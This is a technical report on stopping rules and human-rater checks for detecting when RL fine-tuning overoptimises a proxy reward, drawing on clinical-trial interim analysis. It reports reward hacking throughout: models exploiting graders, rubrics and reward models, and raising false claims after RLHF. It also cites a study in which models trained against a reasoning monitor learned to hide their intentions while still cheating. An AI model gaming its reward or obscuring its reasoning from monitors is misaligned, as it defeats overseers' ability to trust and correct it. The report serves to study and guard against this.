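# Interim monitoring rules for halting fine-tuning when true performance may be falling

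## What interim monitoring is and why a fine-tuning run may need it

Interim monitoring of a fine-tuning run means checking at planned times during training whether the model is really getting better, and stopping the run under rules the developers wrote before it began. Suppose a company trains a chat model for two weeks. Software scores every answer, and the average score rises each day. On the tenth day, raters compare pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from a copy saved on the sixth day, without knowing which is which. They mostly prefer the older copy's answers. The model has become worse over those four days even though its score rose, so the developers could not have detected the decline from the score alone.

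### How the score can rise while quality falls

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model writes an answer to a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, too many for people to score every answer, so developers use an automatic grader. The grader is often a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained the summarising model to score highly with the reward model. Other developers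 use a language model that marks answers against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or an automatic test such as running the code that the model wrote.

The score from any grader is the proxy reward, the quantity that training maximises. The proxy reward only approximates true performance, which is the quality the developers want.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the basic reason why proxy scores and true quality can diverge. A reward model has limited capacity and learns from a modest number of comparisons over a narrow range of texts. Training then pushes the main model towards texts outside that range, where nobody has checked the scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt: a good one and a mediocre one, each produced 49% of the time, and a bad one, produced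 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy looks sound on everyday output because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one and the bad answer rarely appears. But the bad answer has the highest proxy score, so it becomes the usual answer if training pushes hard enough.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the model in training apologised persistently until the run collapsed. Rubrics can fail too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a rubric leaves out precision, relevance and concision, a model can meet every listed criterion while its answers get worse in those respects. A grader can also give credit for content that is missing from the answer.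 *MetaRubric* (2026) reports this from a run whose reward rose while a panel of stronger AI judges marked the answers down.

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with better true performance. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers detect overfitting by scoring the model on prompts kept out of training. This test can miss overoptimisation, because the model has become better at earning the grader's score on new prompts as well as old ones. The evidence has to come from outside the grader, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a high reward-model score against fresh human judgements.

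Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether the grader's errors favour the behaviour that training then amplifies. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so training on it does no damage. Besides a rise followed by a fall, the paper lists other courses that true performance can take, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Whichever view is right, the proxy reward rises whether true performance improves or declines, so somebody has to examine the model's answers to tell which is happening.

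KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how far training has moved a model. It compares the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the same text, and it is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Many training set-ups subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues did so to stop the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and found that its score followed a regular curve as KL divergence grew. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. But a model can reach the same KL divergence whether its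 answers have become better or worse. In a run that *Autorubric* (2026) describes, KL divergence stayed bounded while the score on validation prompts fell. KL divergence may therefore help a team decide when to call in human raters, but it cannot replace their ratings.

The raters examine a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Checkpoints make interim monitoring possible because developers can compare an old model with a new one and go back to the old one.

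### What an interim analysis is

A clinical trial assigns patients at random to different treatments and compares the results after a planned number of patients have completed it. Large trials take years, but results come in gradually, and if the new treatment is hurting people, the investigators should find out before the last patient finishes. They therefore plan interim analyses, which are examinations of the data before the planned end at which the trial may stop. This report calls them looks, both in trials and in fine-tuning runs. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) distinguishes looks for efficacy, when the treatment may already have been shown to work, from looks for futility, when the trial may no longer have a fair chance of reaching its goal, and looks for safety.

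The investigators write down beforehand when they will check the data and what result would justify stopping. The protocol of *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)*, for example, schedules a check for harm when a quarter of the data are in, and checks for lack of benefit at one half and three quarters. In such trials a data monitoring committee, usually independent of the sponsor, reviews the interim results and recommends whether to continue. The committee is also called a "data and safety monitoring board", among other names, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator.

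Medical trials did not always have stopping rules set in advance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of the trials, they had analysed results midway, often every four to six months. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none and decided as they saw fit. At least some fine-tuning work is at that stage now. *Autorubric* monitored ten checkpoints and reported the best, and it states that no stopping rule was set beforehand and that training ran well past that checkpoint. This is one paper, and more candid than most, so it is weak evidence about general practice.

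### False halts and missed declines

A stopping rule can make two kinds of error. A false halt stops a run whose true performance has not fallen, and the developers lose the improvement that further training would have brought. A missed decline lets a run continue after its true performance has fallen by an amount that matters, so the developers pay for training that makes the model worse and may release the result. With a fixed number of judgements, making one error rarer makes the other more common, so reducing both requires more or better evidence.

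Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, measured both errors in a simulator that mixed overoptimising runs with healthy ones. Ending every run at a fixed point caught all the overoptimising runs but also stopped nearly two thirds of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss (the error measure that training reduces) reached a plateau missed more than 60% of the overoptimising runs and stopped about a quarter of the healthy ones. A rule that ended a run after two successive falls in a separate quality score missed under 1% of overoptimising runs and stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues drew the quality curves themselves, so those last two rates are not reliable estimates for human raters and a real model. The failure of the loss-based rule is more informative, because the loss levels off in both healthy and overoptimising runs in real training, as it does in the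 simulator.

Each additional look at the data adds another chance of a false halt. Pocock tabulated the effect for two equally good treatments, with investigators testing for a difference at the usual 5% level. The risk of a false positive is 5% with one test, 8% with two, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and investigators who never stop testing are certain to find a "difference" eventually. About half of these false positives would make the new treatment look worse, and only those correspond to false halts. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives 14% for five tests. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline on reporting trials, puts the risk for five looks near 19%, which is probably a slip, since that is Pocock's figure for ten.

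Early looks are especially likely to mislead because results from small samples vary widely. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of two identical treatments in which a gap of 16 successes, with 143 patients in each group, was significant at the 5% level. The same gap at the end of the trial was far from significant. The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need, and a stopping boundary sets how much stronger. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson, a British statistician, with explaining the problem and its remedy to clinicians in two pages. But the remedy became routine only after US and European regulators endorsed it in 1998.

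### How far the comparison with trials holds

Gathering evidence takes a lot of resources in both settings. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours for the comparisons behind their reward model, and about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to fine-tune their larger model. Most teams could not have people judge every checkpoint thoroughly, so they must choose a few and draw conclusions from limited data.

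People running trials and fine-tuning runs also want to carry on. Pocock expected investigators' enthusiasm for a trial to colour any decision to stop it, and a team that has watched its reward curve climb for a week will feel much the same. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in adapting trial rules to A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. The calculated error rates hold only if the company acts on the rule at once, but the owners of a test often wait to check other measures first. In a fine-tuning run, waiting like this can mean that the team fails to act on a decline the rule has detected. Ciolino and colleagues, however, think stopping rules should not bind a committee, which should weigh the interim result with everything else it knows about the trial. A team can respect both concerns by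 deciding beforehand who may overrule a boundary, and on what grounds.

A team that wants to continue may also be tempted to reinterpret the results. If raters find the new checkpoint less accurate but friendlier, the team can decide after the fact that friendliness was the main goal. For trials with several outcomes, Pocock advised giving one of them primary importance and treating the rest as informal checks. He also recommended keeping interim results partly secret, because interesting but inconclusive differences affect how investigators behave afterwards.

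The differences between clinical trials and fine-tuning matter just as much when designing a rule. Developers can pause a run and roll it back, discarding recent training and resuming from an earlier checkpoint, whereas a doctor cannot undo a treatment. Developers can also test the same checkpoint again with as many new prompts as their budget allows, while a trial has only the patients it has enrolled. A false halt may therefore do no more than leave some processors idle and require a second round of judging, so it is reasonable to pause a run on weaker evidence than a trial committee would want before ending a trial.

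The other difference, which makes monitoring harder, is that a model in training changes between looks. Patients in a trial normally receive the same drug throughout, so every new result adds to the evidence about one fixed treatment. In a training run, judgements from the second look describe an older checkpoint, and a decline may begin only after the fourth. If a team tests only the new judgements at each look, the chance of at least one false positive also grows faster than in Pocock's table, reaching about 23% after five tests at the 5% level and 40% after ten. Pooling old judgements with new ones avoids some of this increase but may make a recent fall look smaller. Trial boundaries therefore need some adjustment before they suit a training run.

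### The decisions in a monitoring plan

*Guidance for biostatisticians on their essential contributions to clinical and translational research* recommends that a trial protocol state the timing and number of interim looks and the method of controlling both kinds of error. Hopewell and colleagues want trial reports to also state who carried out the looks and who decided to continue, stop or modify the trial. A plan for a fine-tuning run needs all of this, plus a few things that trials do not have. The list below follows a practical order, since most answers depend on earlier ones.

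1. What the raters judge: which aspect of quality, on which prompts, and with what question about each pair of answers.
2. Which saved model serves as the reference checkpoint, against which the raters compare later ones.
3. How large a fall in the win rate would matter, and how often the developers will accept a false halt or a missed decline. (The win rate is the share of blinded comparisons in which raters prefer the new checkpoint to the reference, a tie counting as half.)
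4. How many looks to hold, and whether to time them by training steps, proxy reward or KL divergence.
5. How many judgements to buy for each look.
6. Where the stopping boundary lies at each look, both for a harm rule, which stops the run because the model is getting worse, and for a futility rule, if the team wants one, which stops it because the goal is now out of reach.
7. How much weight, if any, judgements of earlier checkpoints keep once the model has changed.
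8. Who sees the results, who may stop the run, and who may overrule the boundary.
9. What happens after a crossing: whether the team pauses, repeats the judgements, rolls back, repairs the grader or ends the run, and what it must establish before training resumes.

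## How true performance falls during a run, and when to check

A team has to schedule its checks before it knows when, or whether, the model will start to get worse. Researchers have tracked the proxy reward alongside a separate measure of quality in several runs. Quality began to fall within the first tenth of one run and more than a third of the way through another, so a schedule has to suit both early and late declines.

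### A curve for the rise and fall

The best-known description of the decline is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced raters with a gold-standard reward model, whose output is called the gold score. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained language models to score highly on the proxies and recorded the gold score during training.

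In the reinforcement learning runs the gold score rose, peaked and fell, and it stayed close to this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model, taken over whole answers. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. A larger α means a steeper climb, and a larger β means further training does more damage.

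The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting this value into the formula gives a peak gain of β times the distance at the peak.

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.59 when d = 5.29, a KL divergence of about 28. If training continues to a KL divergence of 64, the gain drops to 1.41, about a ninth below its peak. At a KL divergence of about 207, the model has lost all of its improvement.

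The decline starts slowly whatever the constants are. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, the model still has 92% of its peak gain. At four times it has 61%, and at about 7.4 times it has none. A check shortly after the peak will find little wrong, and the team loses little by missing the exact peak. Comparing two checkpoints on opposite sides of the peak is more misleading. In the example, the gain is 1.41 at KL divergences of both 9 and 64, so raters comparing those checkpoints would call them equal, although the model got better and then worse in between.

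Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β in these experiments, while α hardly changed, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The size of the model being trained made little difference, with models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence. A team cannot look up its own peak, because estimating α and β requires more measurements of true performance than it has.

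The curve is also an average over many prompts, and the pattern for a single prompt can be quite different. In a related experiment, the researchers had a model write many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With ten answers, the top one was "A sponge". With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

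*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also supports the formula for methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. But it fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep climb. Gao and colleagues also warned that it might break down for models able to manipulate their grader deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do. Current models are far more capable, so the formula is better for comparing schedules than for predicting when a particular run will peak.

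### Declines in more recent runs

In the four studies below, the researchers scored the checkpoints with a larger reward model, a stronger language model or an answer key instead of human judges.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in repeated rounds. After each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and fine-tuned again. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the raters. Its score, the gold score, was measured on answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps of a 6,000-step round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, if each round had started from the original model. When each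 round continued from the previous round's final model, the damage persisted, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model may therefore fail to repair a badly overoptimised model, which is a strong reason to detect a decline early.

Training against a rubric grader can produce the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade its answers. Every 20 steps, the cheap grader and a stronger language model costing 20 times as much scored answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the cheap grader's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger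 judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

The stronger judge could be wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the proxy rose. They accept that the judge's errors might have changed as the model's style changed. But the late answers looked bad in themselves. They were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run every one reached the length limit. The paper's remedy, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, reduced the fall in science to 16.4 points at best, so a team that uses such a remedy still needs to monitor the run.

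Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was the sum of separate rewards for a correct answer, for wording supported by the search results, and for economical, well-formed searches. The model could earn the search rewards even when its answer was wrong. At step 1,000 the training score was near 0.50 and looked healthy, but exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match an answer key, had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

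The earliest decline comes from an experiment with a deliberately poor proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for being right. It answered 50%, 44% and 33% of the test questions correctly at steps 15, 30 and 45 of a 476-step run. Sampling error is large because there were only 84 questions, and the drop was from 42 correct answers to 28. But accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50% before training to 7% after it, which leaves little doubt about the direction. Most of the loss came from missing answers, because the model filled its limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) with legal prose and seldom reached the line where it was supposed to answer yes or no.

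These measurements show no initial rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists this as one of the other patterns. Few developers would choose such a crude proxy on purpose, but a team that does not yet know how good its proxy is cannot assume the first tenth of the run is safe.

These studies' estimates of when performance peaks are less reliable because they didn't use human raters. An answer key is objective but measures only correctness. A reward model or language model may share some of the proxy's errors. If so, it would keep giving high scores after people had begun to notice a decline, and human raters would put the peak earlier than these studies do. This is another reason to start checking early.

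### Spacing the looks

The simplest schedule spaces checks at equal intervals of training steps. Equal intervals of KL divergence work badly early in the run, even though the fitted curve depends on KL divergence. In the runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Because it grows slowly at first, checks at equally spaced values of it bunch together near the end of the run.

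The table compares three ways to place four looks in a run of 1,000 steps that ends at a KL divergence of 64. It shows how much of the peak gain would remain at the first look after the peak, according to the fitted curve. The late peak is from the example above, and the early peak falls at step 88.

| Spacing | Steps at which looks occur | KL divergence | Gain left after a late peak (step 662) | Gain left after an early peak (step 88) |
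|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in KL divergence | 500, 707, 866, 1,000 | 16, 32, 48, 64 | almost 100% | none: far worse than the starting model |
| Equal in steps | 250, 500, 750, 1,000 | 4, 16, 36, 64 | 99% | none: slightly worse than the starting model |
| Doubling steps | 125, 250, 500, 1,000 | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 89% | 92% |

The formula is least reliable near the start, so the last column is only a rough guide, but the difference between the schedules is large. Doubling the interval does slightly worse if the peak comes late and much better if it comes early. If the peak falls between the first and last checks, at least one check will be at a checkpoint with at least 94% of the peak gain, so the team will also have a good checkpoint to return to.

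A sensible compromise is to double the interval early in the run and then switch to equal steps. For the run in the table, the looks could come at steps 60, 125, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. The two added looks each require more judgements and create another chance of a false halt. More frequent checks can be worthwhile when each one takes few resources. In the *EvalStop* simulator, automatic checks every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, against less than 1% for checks every 30%. Human looks take much more, so a team would not want the 20 looks that a 5% interval requires.

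Training steps are also the safest basis for the schedule because they keep advancing. A strong KL penalty makes the KL divergence level off, so looks timed by it would stop while training continued. Proxy reward can also level off, as it did in Verma's run. In addition, if a team has changed the grader since an earlier run, it can't reuse the reward level at which that run went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared several reward designs on the same task. A design that gave some credit for correct formatting reached a training reward of 0.358, against 0.216 for a design that rewarded only exact matches, but its best exact-match rate was slightly lower, at 20.5% against 21.6%.

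If the team retrains or replaces the grader during the run, the early looks should start again, because the new proxy has new weaknesses and true performance can follow a new curve. Gao and colleagues worked out the ideal case, in which α and β stay the same and the distances from successive rounds add up. Dividing a total distance d equally between k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score and makes the peak k times as distant, so two rounds would double the distance that training could safely cover. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest a smaller benefit in practice, since most of their methods gained little after the third round.

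### Why a small KL divergence does not show that a run is safe

A model's behaviour can change a lot while its KL divergence from the starting model is still small, so a small divergence is not a good reason to postpone checks. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of bad answer 2% of the time, and training makes it give that kind every time without altering anything else. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.02), or about 3.9, which is far below the peak of 28 in the earlier example, although every answer is now bad. If only half of the answers are bad, the KL divergence is about 1.3.

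KL divergence can also rise while a model's quality stays the same, because the model can change its phrasing in ways that neither help nor harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists KL tracking as a way to detect broad shifts in a model's output with little compute, and lists other methods for narrower faults.

Published thresholds are hard to transfer for the same reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a KL divergence above 15 means the model has moved too far. Wolf and colleagues saw the gold score turn negative only when KL divergence exceeded about 200. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, the logged KL divergence was 0.007 when accuracy had already dropped to 33%. These numbers may not be on the same scale, because some training software averages KL divergence per token and some totals it over the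 whole answer. A team can compare KL divergence with its own earlier runs if it uses the same measurement method, but a low value does not justify skipping a planned check.

### Extra looks prompted by automatic signals

Between planned looks, software can scan every checkpoint for signs of trouble at little cost. If a sign appears, the team brings in raters early. The sign does not have to prove that the model is worse, because the raters will decide that.

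Answer length is the easiest signal to track. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, the average answer grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, almost at the limit. Yang and colleagues' science run ended the same way. Longer answers can be better, particularly on hard problems, so growing length is a reason to inspect the answers rather than halt the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends counting the distinct three-word sequences in each answer, since a falling count suggests the model is repeating itself. It advises developers to read the 20 answers with the highest reward and look for a shared trick, such as opening every answer with praise for the question.

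Entropy measures how varied the model's next-word choices are. Verma found that entropy usually changed first in his runs, followed by KL divergence, while reward and test accuracy lagged behind the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. This would make entropy a useful early warning, but the evidence is one practitioner's experience with a particular set of models. Yang and colleagues also found lower entropy in the runs that declined most, but they averaged it over steps 300 to 600, after the gold score had peaked, so their result does not show that entropy falls first.

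A team can also check whether the proxy still agrees with a better judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how closely the proxy's scores match an independent measure of quality on a fixed kind of task. If the match weakens while the average proxy score rises, the team should investigate, even if neither score has crossed a threshold. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge could provide that measure. It was too expensive to run on every training answer, so they ran it every 20 steps, and its score began to fall hundreds of steps before the run ended.

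Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a more elaborate detector into the reward model. They trained the reward model to reduce each answer to a compact set of numbers that kept mainly the information needed to predict people's preferences. When answers are plotted by these numbers, those from the model before reinforcement learning form a cluster. The detector measures how far each new answer lies from the cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape, and flags the answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far out. The share of flagged answers shows how serious exploitation of the reward model has become. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far outside the cluster.

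The researchers then used this share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, an older open model. The stopped model did better than models trained with a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged this comparison and had also identified which answers exploited the reward model, so human raters might disagree with either judgment. More fundamentally, the detector can only use what the reward model represents, so it may miss faults that the reward model does not capture. It may also flag a good new style of answer because it is unusual. It is therefore better suited to prompting human review than to ending a run by itself.

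A warning signal needs to be partly independent of the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that only looked expert, but built it from citations, jargon and length, the same features they rewarded. The score started high and soon reached its ceiling, where it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Developers should also keep the signal out of the reward. Wang and colleagues describe coding experiments in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor of the models' written reasoning as part of the training signal. The models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and they continued to cheat.

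The team should set its warning thresholds before the run, ideally using earlier runs that went well. It should also set aside judgements for a limited number of extra looks, perhaps two, and include those looks when it calculates the risk of a false halt. A warning can add a look to the schedule, but the team should never skip a scheduled look because there was no warning, since none of these signals covers every way a model can get worse.

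## Choosing what raters judge and what each checkpoint is compared with

A 47% win rate against an older checkpoint may mean that the model is getting worse, that the prompts were unusual, or that the older checkpoint was exceptionally good. To interpret the figure, the team needs to know which prompts the raters saw, who the raters were and which checkpoint produced the other answers, so it should decide all three before the run.

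### Setting up the comparison

The prompts should resemble what users will ask, and none should appear in the training data. A random sample of real requests is the most realistic choice, but real requests vary so much that small differences between models are hard to see. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compared Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own prompts and choose between two models' answers, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions. The variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as large in the Arena. Lee recommends open-ended prompts for realism and a curated set for ranking models on a small budget. A team monitoring a run can get some of both advantages by drawing new prompts at random for each look but keeping the proportions fixed, for example 40% writing, 30% coding and 30% advice. The fixed proportions keep the team from mistaking a change in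 the mix of prompts for a change in the model.

Raters should be able to judge the quality they are asked to rate. Most users can tell whether an explanation of a tax form is clear, but it takes an accountant to tell whether it is correct. The mix of raters should also stay the same from one interim look to the next.

In each blinded comparison, software decides at random which checkpoint's answer appears on the left, so a habit of favouring the left-hand answer helps both checkpoints equally.

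The treatment of ties can change the result considerably. Lee discards ties because they give no information about which model is better, whereas the win rate counts each as half a win. Suppose raters prefer the new checkpoint in 10 of 100 comparisons, prefer the reference in 20 and call 70 ties. The win rate is 45% over all the prompts with ties counted as halves, and 33% over only the prompts where raters saw a difference. Counting ties as halves suits a team that cares about the average user, but the team should also record the number of ties, because a split of 45 to 55 with no ties gives the same win rate for a very different model.

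### One primary measure and a few named harms

The overall win rate is a good primary measure because it covers many kinds of improvement and decline, but it can hide serious faults. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, point out that an average can rise while performance falls for one language or one group of customers. An average can also hide individual answers that have become worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right under the old version and is wrong under the new one. A model could produce many negative flips and still win 55% of comparisons if its other answers had become more pleasant to read.

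A team should therefore name a few likely harms in advance and measure each one separately. False claims are an obvious candidate. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8b, an open model, as a shopping assistant with product data that the customer did not have. After RLHF, the model claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 84.5% of cases where the data did not specify it, up from 20.9% before, and in 67.9% of cases where the product lacked it, up from 11.8%. A language model classified the claims, but their truth was determined from the product data.

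Vaguer harms are harder to measure. Liang and colleagues also asked people to identify faults such as empty rhetoric and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between these raters was only 0.03 to 0.18. A useful harm measure asks for something that two careful raters would usually mark the same way, as in this example:

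| Measure | What the rater decides | Smallest decline that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (primary) | Which of two answers is better | Win rate of 45% |
| False claims | Whether the answer asserts something that the supplied facts do not support | 3 percentage points more answers than the reference |
| Flattery | Whether the answer agrees with a mistake that the user made in the prompt | 5 points more |
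| Unsafe advice | Whether following the answer could cause injury or serious loss | 1 point more |

The three harms need their own prompts, because few ordinary requests contain a user's mistake or invite dangerous advice. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and the team compares how often each harm appears in the two sets of answers.

The last column holds the margins, which depend on a judgment about consequences that no statistical formula can make. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's drug regulator, says investigators should justify a safety margin by stating what increase in risk would be acceptable. It strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards, because nobody can show convincingly that the results did not influence the change. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect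 against Degradation* notes that investigators may also start with a wide margin to avoid the time and cost of a huge trial.

That paper also describes a limit from drug regulation. A new treatment should usually keep at least half of the old treatment's effect, and investigators use this limit or the largest acceptable loss, whichever is narrower. Suppose raters preferred the reference checkpoint to the starting model in 62% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 66%. The lower end of that interval gives a cautious estimate of the gain, 8 points above an even split. Keeping half of it allows a loss of 4 points, so the 5-point margin in the table would be too wide. This is only a rough guide for fine-tuning, since win rates against different opponents do not add up exactly.

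### Which checkpoint to compare with

The simplest reference is the starting model. It never changes, so results from different looks are easy to compare, and they show whether training has helped overall. But it is a poor reference for detecting a fall from a later peak. A model that has improved a lot and then lost half the gain is still much better than the starting model, and raters will keep preferring it until nearly all of the gain is gone.

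Comparing each checkpoint with the last accepted one works well for catching sudden falls, but it can miss a slow decline. If each checkpoint is worse than its predecessor by less than the margin, or by less than the raters can detect, it passes and becomes the next reference, and the losses add up.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, explains that drug B may prove non-inferior to drug A, and drug C to drug B, while small losses accumulate unnoticed. Medical researchers call this "biocreep". *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends using the same high-quality comparator throughout a network of trials.

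*TAME* (2026) found something similar in software that revises its own prompt. It tested rules for accepting edits on the basis of small samples. A rule with no margin accepted 12 edits per run, and 45% of them brought no gain in the test average. In 7 of 10 runs, the prompt in use at some point scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one. With a margin of one standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the measurement), no run fell that far. The rule with the margin accepted a third as many edits, and the final gain was about the same.

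Comparing a new checkpoint with the best one so far can suggest a decline that hasn't happened, because teams usually identify the best checkpoint by its score, and the top score is partly luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. When all the candidates are equally good, the expected overstatement is the standard error of one score multiplied by the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. For five checkpoints that maximum is 1.16, so with a standard error of 3 points, the top score is on average about 3.5 points too high. A sixth checkpoint that is just as good will therefore appear about 3.5 points worse on average. The overstatement is smaller when the checkpoints really differ.

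Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, studied the decision to replace a selected model with an updated version. In that setting, this bias protects against false upgrades because the old model's luck makes the update look worse. They proved that, under certain conditions, a team can reuse the old model's scores and still keep the rate of false upgrades below a chosen limit. In a harm rule, the same bias causes false halts because it can make performance seem to have fallen when it hasn't.

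The usual remedy is to test both models again on fresh examples. Chen and Li object that this can halve the number of pairs a budget buys, because the team must score the old model again as well as the new one. This matters less when human raters compare two answers at once, because each judgement already covers both models. The team should ignore the score that made an earlier checkpoint look best and have raters compare that checkpoint with the new one on new prompts.

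A sensible rule is to keep one reference checkpoint and replace it only when a later checkpoint has clearly beaten it on fresh judgements, never when the later one is merely "not much worse". A worse model then seldom becomes the reference, which prevents a slow decline over successive replacements. The reference also improves as the model does, which makes a later fall visible. It may lag a little behind the true peak, so a small fall from that peak can still go unnoticed.

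### Two burdens of proof

Suppose raters prefer the new checkpoint in 47% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 52%, and the smallest decline that matters is a drop to a 45% win rate. A team that stops only when the data show a decline will continue, because the interval includes 50%. It would stop if it instead required the data to rule out a win rate below 45%, because the interval extends down to 42%.

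Statisticians call the stricter requirement a non-inferiority test. In the form EMA describes, the whole 95% interval must lie above the margin, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority to 2.5%.

Zhang, Wu and Qian compared the two burdens of proof for releasing an updated model. In their example, the model's true score has fallen by 0.20, the acceptable fall is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the data show excessive harm would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which requires evidence that any fall is acceptably small, would release it less than 0.1% of the time. Noisier data make the first rule easier to pass and the second harder.

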